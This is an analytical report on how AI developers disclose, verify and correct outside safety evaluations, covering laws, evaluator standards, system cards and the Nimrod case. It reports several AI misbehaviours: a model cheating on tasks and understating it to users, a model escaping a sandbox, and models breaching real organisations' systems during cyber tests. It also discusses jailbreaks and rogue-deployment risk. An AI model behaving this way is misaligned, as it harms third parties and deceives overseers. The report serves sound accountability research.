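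Anthropic also commissions a third-party check of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would show that a review took place but not whether it was done well.

The policy does address untrustworthy evidence in one unusual case, when AI systems can automate research. Those systems may produce much of the analysis behind a safety argument and be able to manipulate it. Anthropic recommends that developers then carefully analyse whether much of the key evidence is suspect. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. An outside evaluator that uses an AI system to score its transcripts would have the same problem with its evidence.

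### Other companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score predates the third version of its policy, so it is little evidence about the rules described above.

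One criterion concerns replication of evaluations by third parties, which is closer to verification than anything in the laws. But it covers the developer's own tests, so a company could meet it without anyone checking Larkfield's test. Stelling and colleagues also assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it.

Most of the twelve companies studied use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similarly flexible about outside testing, which it promises if the company judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Many of the companies had not committed to checking their own work thoroughly either, as seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

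A developer's practice can be better than its written policy. In Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer describes its outside testing in an answer that uses "Critical Capability Levels", Google DeepMind's name for its risk thresholds. The testers choose their own methods, then give the developer their analyses, raw data and materials. The developer's experts review the model's outputs, rate the severity of any harm and write the reports.

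The developer's examination of the outside testers' raw data is a check on their work. But the developer also decides how serious each finding is, and a reader who sees only the developer's report can't tell whether the testers agreed with those ratings. A safety case that relies on this process should state that the developer both examined the data and assigned the ratings.

### Standards for evaluators and their reports

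Reporting standards could ask for more than the law does. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, sets out how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how its results informed decisions. These details make a test much easier to check, but a reader still needs to know whether anyone has checked it.

Evaluators have written standards for their own working conditions. According to NPR, several have adopted one called AEF-1, which includes questions about an evaluation's conditions and any conflicts of interest. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio disclosed under this standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at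 least 20 business days, and the EU code calls the same period appropriate for most evaluations.

Safety case authors need this kind of disclosure. It lets anyone who cites SecureBio's result see that the test was short and warn the reader. But the disclosure comes from the evaluator, and none of the laws above requires the developer to copy it into the safety case.

On 18 September 2026 the industry group behind AEF-1 published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They set five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

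1. The evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes a reward depend on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. The evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only within a time limit.
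4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues even after such findings.
5. Access matches that of the company's own highly privileged staff, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Accenture's work for Anthropic would have trouble meeting the first condition, because Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

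The letter is stronger on terms and access than any of the laws, but it doesn't address who checks the evaluators. Its second and third conditions would help indirectly. If two organisations test the same model and explain why their results differ, each partly checks the other, and published evidence gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. The signatories are most concerned about interference from companies because that is what they experience.

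### The instruments compared

The table lists what each law, policy or standard requires about an outside party like Larkfield. Anthropic's policy has two rows because it has different rules for tests and reviews.

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Must the evaluator be named? | Must terms be disclosed? | Must unverified work be marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, with binding duties behind it | In effect yes, to the AI Office | Access and resources, to the AI Office | No |
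| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy, on outside tests | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy, on external reviews | Voluntary | In effect yes, since the review is public | No | No |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | The evaluator publishes its own disclosure | Yes, including conflicts of interest | NPR's account mentions no such rule |
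| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Voluntary | Not stated | Yes | No |

No law, official code or company policy in the table requires a developer to say when nobody has checked an outside result. A developer could comply with all of them and present Larkfield's figure the same way as a figure it had verified.

### The case for a mandatory rule

When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that writes "we have not seen the transcripts" looks worse than a competitor that has not seen them either but says nothing. Requiring all developers to disclose whether they have seen the transcripts would remove most of this disadvantage.

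Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" and that changing this requires legal mandates. A rule requiring developers to publish whether anyone else had examined the data would strengthen the evaluators' position, because developers would have a reason to offer them enough time and a contract that allowed checking. In California, the ban on misleading statements would then apply to a specific claim about who had examined which data, which a court could assess more easily than a general impression of thoroughness.

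Experts whom California's governor asked for advice argued for independent checks on companies' safety claims in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They based their principles on "trust but verify" and drew on consumer products and energy to make their case. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quotes their warning that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI fears that without third-party verification the authorities will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

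### The case against

There may not be enough people to check outside tests. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. If the law required a second evaluator to check every outside test, these organisations would have to review one another's work and would have less time for their own tests. California's legislators had the same worry when they postponed audits until 2030.

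Some officials doubt that outside assessments are worth requiring. Eastland reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed them as "pseudoscience", and that the administration distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. If the tests are that weak, requiring them by law could make them seem more reliable than they are. But developers already cite these tests, so doubts about their quality are also a good reason to tell readers which results nobody has checked.

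The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poor system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A rule on unverified evidence could fail in the same way if developers complied by adding a standard paragraph about the limits of external testing.

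The rule could also discourage outside testing. If only outside results needed a warning, a developer could avoid it by replacing Larkfield's test with its own, which might not have been independently checked either.

Most of these objections are to making verification compulsory. Requiring developers only to disclose whether a result was verified would take far less work, because they already know the answer. The duty should cover internal results too, so that it doesn't discourage outside tests. It should apply only to results on which the release decision depends, to avoid boilerplate, and the developer should have to state who produced each result, who else examined the data and what they did. The developer would still choose which results to include and might leave out an awkward one, so a regulator would need the power to see the full argument and challenge that choice.

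## What AI developers and evaluators have published

No current rule requires AI developers to say when nobody has checked an outside result, so readers depend on what developers and evaluators choose to disclose. Disclosure varies widely, even within one document. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI named at least five organisations that tested the model and withheld the names of four others.

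### Six documents compared

The table below covers outside work in six documents from 2025 and 2026. METR published two of them, its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The sixth is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, in which Google DeepMind describes its outside testing. That description is a weaker basis for comparison than a system card.

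The selection favours recent documents about the most capable models and includes both the developer's and the evaluator's accounts of one evaluation. It is too small to show how common any practice is. Each row describes a single passage, often from a summary, and a developer may give more detail elsewhere in the same document.

| Document and outside work | Is the outside party named? | Who reports the finding? | Does the developer say it checked the work? | Stated limitation |
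|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's survey account, 2025: tests before release | No | Google DeepMind | Its experts "reviewed model outputs" | None |
| Anthropic, April 2026: outside review of the risk update | No, "some external reviewers" | Nobody yet; the review was still to come | Does not apply | Some text removed "for intellectual property protection" |
| METR, May 2026: AI agents inside four companies | Yes | METR | The companies could comment on a draft | The pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" |
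| METR, June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | Yes | METR | OpenAI reviewed the text | No estimate is "a robust measurement" |
| OpenAI, July 2026: the same evaluation | Yes | OpenAI, under the label "OpenAI's summary" | No, but it compares the finding with its own experiments | The result is not "a robust measurement" |
| OpenAI, July 2026: attacks on safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | OpenAI | It worked to "reproduce and mitigate" the reported attacks | The institute expects more testing "to surface similar jailbreaks" |
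| OpenAI, July 2026: attacks on safeguards by four other organisations | No, "four private red teaming organizations" | OpenAI | It says it mitigated all their findings | A general one: jailbreaks are "an endemic issue" |
| Anthropic, September 2026: METR's work on automated research | Yes | Anthropic | No | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026: an incident during outside testing | No, "a partner" | Anthropic | It rated the incident "low severity" | None |

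Only Google DeepMind describes reviewing outside testers' raw data. The Future of Life Institute adds that the company pays these testers for their time, but this account does not identify them.

OpenAI tried to reproduce the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported. But none of the passages describes a developer repeating an outside test that its model had passed, which would be harder.

OpenAI's card contains something close to such a check, on a test of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI separately ran 350 virology questions from SecureBio and got 55.5%. If the two sets of questions are largely the same, as seems likely, each organisation has roughly repeated the other's measurement. OpenAI does not point this out in either passage, though doing so would have shown readers that this outside result was better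 supported than most.

### Named and unnamed testers

OpenAI gave four private organisations more than a month to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards. They had unusual access, including to the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. OpenAI reports that before launch it mitigated all the weaknesses they found.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar access. In every round of testing up to the card's publication, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. These are prompts that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks it received, but the institute still expected similar ones to turn up.

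Someone who read only about the four private organisations would probably think the safeguards were in much better shape. The institute can publish its own account if it disagrees with OpenAI's, but readers cannot ask an unnamed organisation whether it shares OpenAI's confidence. OpenAI also does not include the institute's result in the six points it lists at the front of the card as the most important to know. One of those points is that OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed".

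The institute had been more specific about an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute's wording is a good limitation statement, which a safety case could copy almost unchanged, because it identifies exactly which version the institute had not verified.

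Naming the outside party helps little if the developer is vague about what that party found. In its September summary, Anthropic judges the risk from automated research to be low and adds that METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic had used nearly the same phrase in June about Claude Mythos 5. A finding is consistent with a claim if it does not contradict it, so the result of a very weak test may be consistent with both safety and danger. Such a result could have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The phrase would even fit METR's review of the February risk report, in which METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

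Anthropic describes METR's testing later in the card, but many people will read or quote only the summary. A more informative sentence would give METR's main result and explain what METR would have expected if the risk were higher.

The same summary reports that during outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic deserves credit for including this adverse finding, which it could easily have left out. But the severity rating is Anthropic's own, and the summary does not identify the partner, so readers can't find out whether the partner would have rated the incident the same way.

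### How METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's card

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. On the same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of the model and released its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The model's estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR considered none of the figures robust.

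OpenAI's full card followed on 9 July, with a one-paragraph summary of METR's work.

| Point | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Three, from about 11 hours to more than 270 | None |
| Reliability | No estimate is robust | The result is not robust |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had tested in the same setup | An "unusually high" rate |
| Possible causes | The model's own tendencies, the prompts and the wording of the tasks | "Improved instruction following" and training for persistence |
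| Other evidence about the model's abilities | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI | Other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| Conclusion | The model would not fully automate AI research and does not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | The model would not fully automate AI research |
| Terms of the work | A non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI had to approve the text | Not mentioned, but there is a link to METR's report |

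OpenAI kept the caveat that the measurement was not robust but left out the numbers that explain it. Its readers therefore cannot tell whether the result might be, say, 10% too high or whether a different scoring rule would multiply it by 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. OpenAI could have made the problem clear by adding the lowest and highest estimates, which would have taken about 20 words.

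OpenAI also added an explanation that does not come from METR and that it marks as its own view. It believes the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent, and says its internal experiments broadly agree. Persistence is plausible, but better instruction following is an odd explanation for strategies that the tasks disallowed.

The UK institute's results in the same card give further reason for doubt. On machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated. In its reasoning, it often called its strategies cheating, but it played them down or left them out when reporting to the user. But in the institute's cyberattack tests, it tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Whether the new model cheats more than GPT-5.5 therefore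 seems to depend on the test.

METR used OpenAI's reports of internal incidents mainly to judge whether the company would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI's summary instead lists them among the grounds for METR's judgement that the model could not fully automate AI research. This is probably a mistake made in condensing the report, but it makes that judgement appear to rest on a kind of evidence that METR did not use for it.

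OpenAI's summary also omits which threshold METR considered. OpenAI concludes from its own tests that the model is below "High" capability in AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that the model did not reach "Critical", the level above, which could also be true of a model well into the "High" range. Because the summary is in the section on self-improvement and doesn't mention "Critical", a reader might well assume that METR supported OpenAI's stronger claim.

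OpenAI's summary is still better than most of the passages in the first table. It is labeled as a summary, keeps the main caveat, discloses that METR relied partly on information from OpenAI, and links to the original, so anyone can compare the two in a few minutes. But a safety case should cite METR's report itself, because five of the seven points compared are incomplete or have a different meaning in OpenAI's version.

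### Notes on independence

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a "note on independence". METR discloses there that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information.

According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would look for confidential material and would not cover conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's judgement about automated research relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so OpenAI could probably have blocked that judgement unless those scores were already public.

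The note is useful because METR separates OpenAI's legal rights from how OpenAI used them. If an evaluator reports only that "the developer made no changes", it leaves out the possibility that the evaluator wrote more cautiously because the developer had the power to make changes. Mentioning only the legal right may make an ordinary confidentiality check sound like censorship. METR considers both facts and sensibly tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

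METR had been open about similar constraints when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. A summary in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* calls that transparency unusual.

On its website, METR also labels each of its model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve of the 15 evaluations are partnerships. The other three all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The labels do not show whether a partner could block the text, so readers still need the note.

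The main weakness of these notes is that others can omit them when citing the work. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation doesn't include METR's note, although OpenAI was the company with the right of approval.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

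Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR based its public report on the approved material and its own tests, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

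In the redaction summary statement near the top of the report, METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond what the report notes. Like an auditor's opinion, the statement covers whether the conclusions can be trusted without the missing text, not how much is missing. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. As a result, according to METR, companies had several interesting supporting details removed without any mention in the report.

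The statement also cannot cover companies that are not in the report. Each participant could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they cannot tell from the report whether a fifth had started. A company with especially bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave. The report is therefore good evidence about the four companies but poor evidence about AI companies in general.

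Unlike OpenAI in the June evaluation, the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but its next report on an OpenAI model again required the company's approval.

METR is unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected the work. Those relationships were part of why it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

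Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normally good editing, but it biases the report if the evaluator holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. A reader of the finished report cannot tell whether METR did this. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader argued in a comment under the online summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is a fair description of the problem, although the four companies also gained credibility by taking part.

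An evaluator's conclusions can be quoted without its caveats. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR says the project's breadth and access allowed it to set a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". This is compatible with the footnote about silent exits, because METR is referring to how much evidence it had, not to the companies' control over participation. But quoting only the progress report would give a more reassuring impression than the Frontier Risk Report does.

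### How developers mark gaps and changes

Anthropic says it redacted text from its April risk update that could increase the risk of misuse, or that could reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Footnotes mark some of the redactions and give the reason for each. Anthropic gives the full text to an internal team that stress-tests the argument, and planned to give it to some outside reviewers. It asks both groups whether the redactions are appropriate.

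Redaction notices show readers roughly where material is missing from the argument, but not how much. A footnote that reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection" could refer to a single figure or to several pages. Anthropic redacted a whole appendix, including its title, from its February risk report. An outside reviewer who has seen the missing text could help by stating whether it supports, weakens or does not affect the conclusion.

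OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and six days later expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who had cited the original version in a safety case would not have seen this caveat. A change log makes such additions easy to find if the safety case gives the date of the version cited.

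### What surveys of the practice have found

The companies in these examples disclose a fair amount. Google disclosed much less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a chronology by the campaign group PauseAI. The model card it published in April 2025 did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them. Google's later *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company considerable room to decide how far outsiders take part.

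Brundage and colleagues' survey of AI auditing found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. That information rarely includes the exact test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. When developers provide deeper access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published. Only METR's entries in the first table set out the terms of the work in any detail, which fits this description.

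Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared five Anthropic system cards with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because those results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Similar practices were common across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than the others about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

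Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also criticises how Anthropic presented the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the result, but Simula says it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". A card can therefore include an outside party's name and figures without the finding having much effect on the impression the card leaves.

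Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard. They classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of these (86%).

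The study behind the 86% figure counted a company as having responded only if it published a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem without announcing it would count as not having responded. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public record is poor, but much weaker evidence that companies ignored the warnings. Casper is also one of the many co-authors of the auditing survey by Brundage and colleagues, so the two studies are not entirely separate sources.

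The poor public record makes it hard for a safety case to show that a developer has fixed the weaknesses an outside test found in an older model. Usually no public document connects a fix to the finding, according to the Belfer Center's figures. The claim of a fix then rests on the developer's word, and anyone writing the safety case should say so.

Records of government responses were similarly sparse. The Belfer Center found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

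### Reasons for saying little

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. OpenAI developed four scenarios for novel biological threats and did not publish them because they could help an attacker. Sharing them with selected outside parties helped produce six new tasks for testing its safeguards. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the important prompts from red-teamers attempting those tasks. However, the secrecy leaves readers unable to judge how difficult the tasks were. A named expert who had seen them could help by stating publicly whether they were realistic.

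Developers can reasonably withhold training methods and the design of internal systems to protect commercial secrets. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks. However, the developer also decides whether keeping something secret matters more than the public benefit of disclosing it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on its redactions, which is a good safeguard as long as the reviewers can publish those comments.

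Outside parties have secrets too, such as test prompts they want to reuse. Google DeepMind therefore does not log or keep what its outside testers enter or receive unless they agree to share it. This protects the testers' methods, but it is not a reason to keep their names secret. Some firms may prefer to stay anonymous for security or commercial reasons. The developer can then say that the firm asked for anonymity, describe the firm's experience, and state who paid it.

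OpenAI said it had long-standing relationships with its four unnamed red-teaming organisations, and presented this as an advantage because they already knew its safeguards. That is a good argument for their competence, but a firm also has more to lose by upsetting a long-standing client. If OpenAI had named the firms, readers could at least look into how much they depend on it.

Companies may also fear bad publicity. The Transformer article used the UK institute's caveat about GPT-5.5 to argue that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. Such coverage might lead a developer to volunteer less information next time. But Transformer also gave OpenAI credit for describing GPT-5.6's misbehaviour in its system card, so openness can improve a company's reputation.

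Candour matters more because developers can be wrong about their own systems for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier.

These reasons justify withholding attack methods, training details and test questions, but rarely whether anybody repeated a test, who paid for it or who could block the results. If OpenAI has not repeated METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol or examined the transcripts, it could say so in its system card without giving an attacker or a competitor anything to use.

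## Correcting the case when outside work proves unsound

Some unchecked outside work will turn out to be wrong. Whoever wrote the safety case then has to find out which claims still hold and tell everyone who relied on the others. Anthropic had to do this twice in the summer of 2026, once over the vendors that supplied its contractors and once over a partner's test environment. The people responsible for the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft did not do this in time.

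### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 risk report, reported that about 50,000 people had this unscreened access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

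The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and alert logging. Anyone who looked for alerts from these platforms would have found none, whether or not contractors had asked dangerous questions.

With the classifiers off, much depended on how carefully the outside vendors screened the people they hired. Anthropic now says many of the vendors could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for the less capable kind of attacker. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

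The February risk report covered none of this. Anthropic admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a reviewer had no claim about the vendors' screening to question. But Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the safeguards in the February summary, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that somebody had carefully vetted everyone who could use the models without classifiers. Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", then corrected that rating to low in August.

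Anthropic also had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

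This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still contain some, at 95% confidence. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in red-teaming, because dangerous questions are part of the job. Clubic describes the exercises as the work of internal teams, which would make this less worrying. If vendors' staff also took part, Anthropic should read all 378. It should also have someone read a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, since the flagged ones cannot show how much the model missed.

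Anthropic could have caught the problem at several points with little effort. Recording the provenance of the vetting claim would have required naming who did the vetting, and a questionnaire to the vendors would probably have exposed their weak screening. An engineer could have logged in as a contractor and sent a request that the classifiers were supposed to block. Counting alerts would also have helped, because red-teamers were deliberately writing harmful requests on these platforms, so eleven months without an alert should have looked impossible.

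Outside review would have helped only if it had covered the chapter with the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a different part of the February report, so even a flawless review of that part would have missed the gap.

### Nimrod, where the gaps had labels

On 2 September 2006, the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

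The Nimrod's safety case dates to 2005, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The contractor BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and held both companies responsible.

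BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards had both labels, including H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot cross-feed duct, the kind of fire that destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off.

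QinetiQ endorsed the case without checking it adequately. The ministry's team relied on both companies, but it had little more than BAE Systems' assurance.

The gap in Anthropic's February report was hard to see because nobody had written about it, whereas in the Nimrod case the author had labelled the gaps. Anyone with the list of hazards could have counted the open ones without knowing anything about fuel systems, and either QinetiQ or the ministry could have refused to sign until each was closed or somebody had justified leaving it open. The provenance record for QinetiQ's endorsement should also have stated what QinetiQ had read, and if nobody could say, the ministry should have treated the case as unreviewed.

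According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That uncertainty matters for deciding who was to blame for the deaths, but it does not defend the safety case, which had the same open hazards whatever started the fire.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 62 of them in full, and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, according to UK MAA (2014). It rejected the recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases", a name close to the one Anthropic later chose for its own reports.

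### A sealed test environment that was not sealed

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, and found three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional company inside a test environment from Irregular, an outside partner, but instead gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

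Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines in Irregular's environment connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic's statement about internet access was therefore an unverified claim about an outside party's work, and the models acted on it. One model noticed evidence that its target was real and stopped, but another continued its attack.

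Either company could have tested every route to the internet before the first run, and Anthropic accepts that this would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It says both could also have used real-time monitoring and read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The companies should also have written down which of them was responsible for isolating the machines. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

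A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A major security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic now asks partners who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain valid even if the environment turns out to be open, unlike a statement that there is no internet access.

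The first count of three incidents missed a fourth, which dated from January, three months before the earliest of the others, and which Anthropic did not discover until August. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked which period and models the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to find all four. The first announcement disclosed how many runs Anthropic had reviewed, but readers also needed to know what the search had left out.

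### What should reopen a case

An author who waits for proof that the conclusion is wrong will usually reopen the case too late. It is better to list the events that require another look before any of them happens, because a developer about to release a model will find reasons why a particular event doesn't count. Most of the list can come from the three cases above and Anthropic's change logs.

| Event | Example |
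|---|---|
| The outside party revises or withdraws its work | Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, produced a newer version of its report on Claude Mythos Preview |
| Another developer reports a fault that could exist here too | OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, and Anthropic began its own search two days later |
| An outsider reports a problem | A tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models |
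| The author discovers an outside party that the case does not mention | Vendors had screened the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms |
| An item is still open when people start to rely on the case | Hazard H73 on the Nimrod |
| The system has changed since the outside work | A developer replaces the filter that an outside firm tested |

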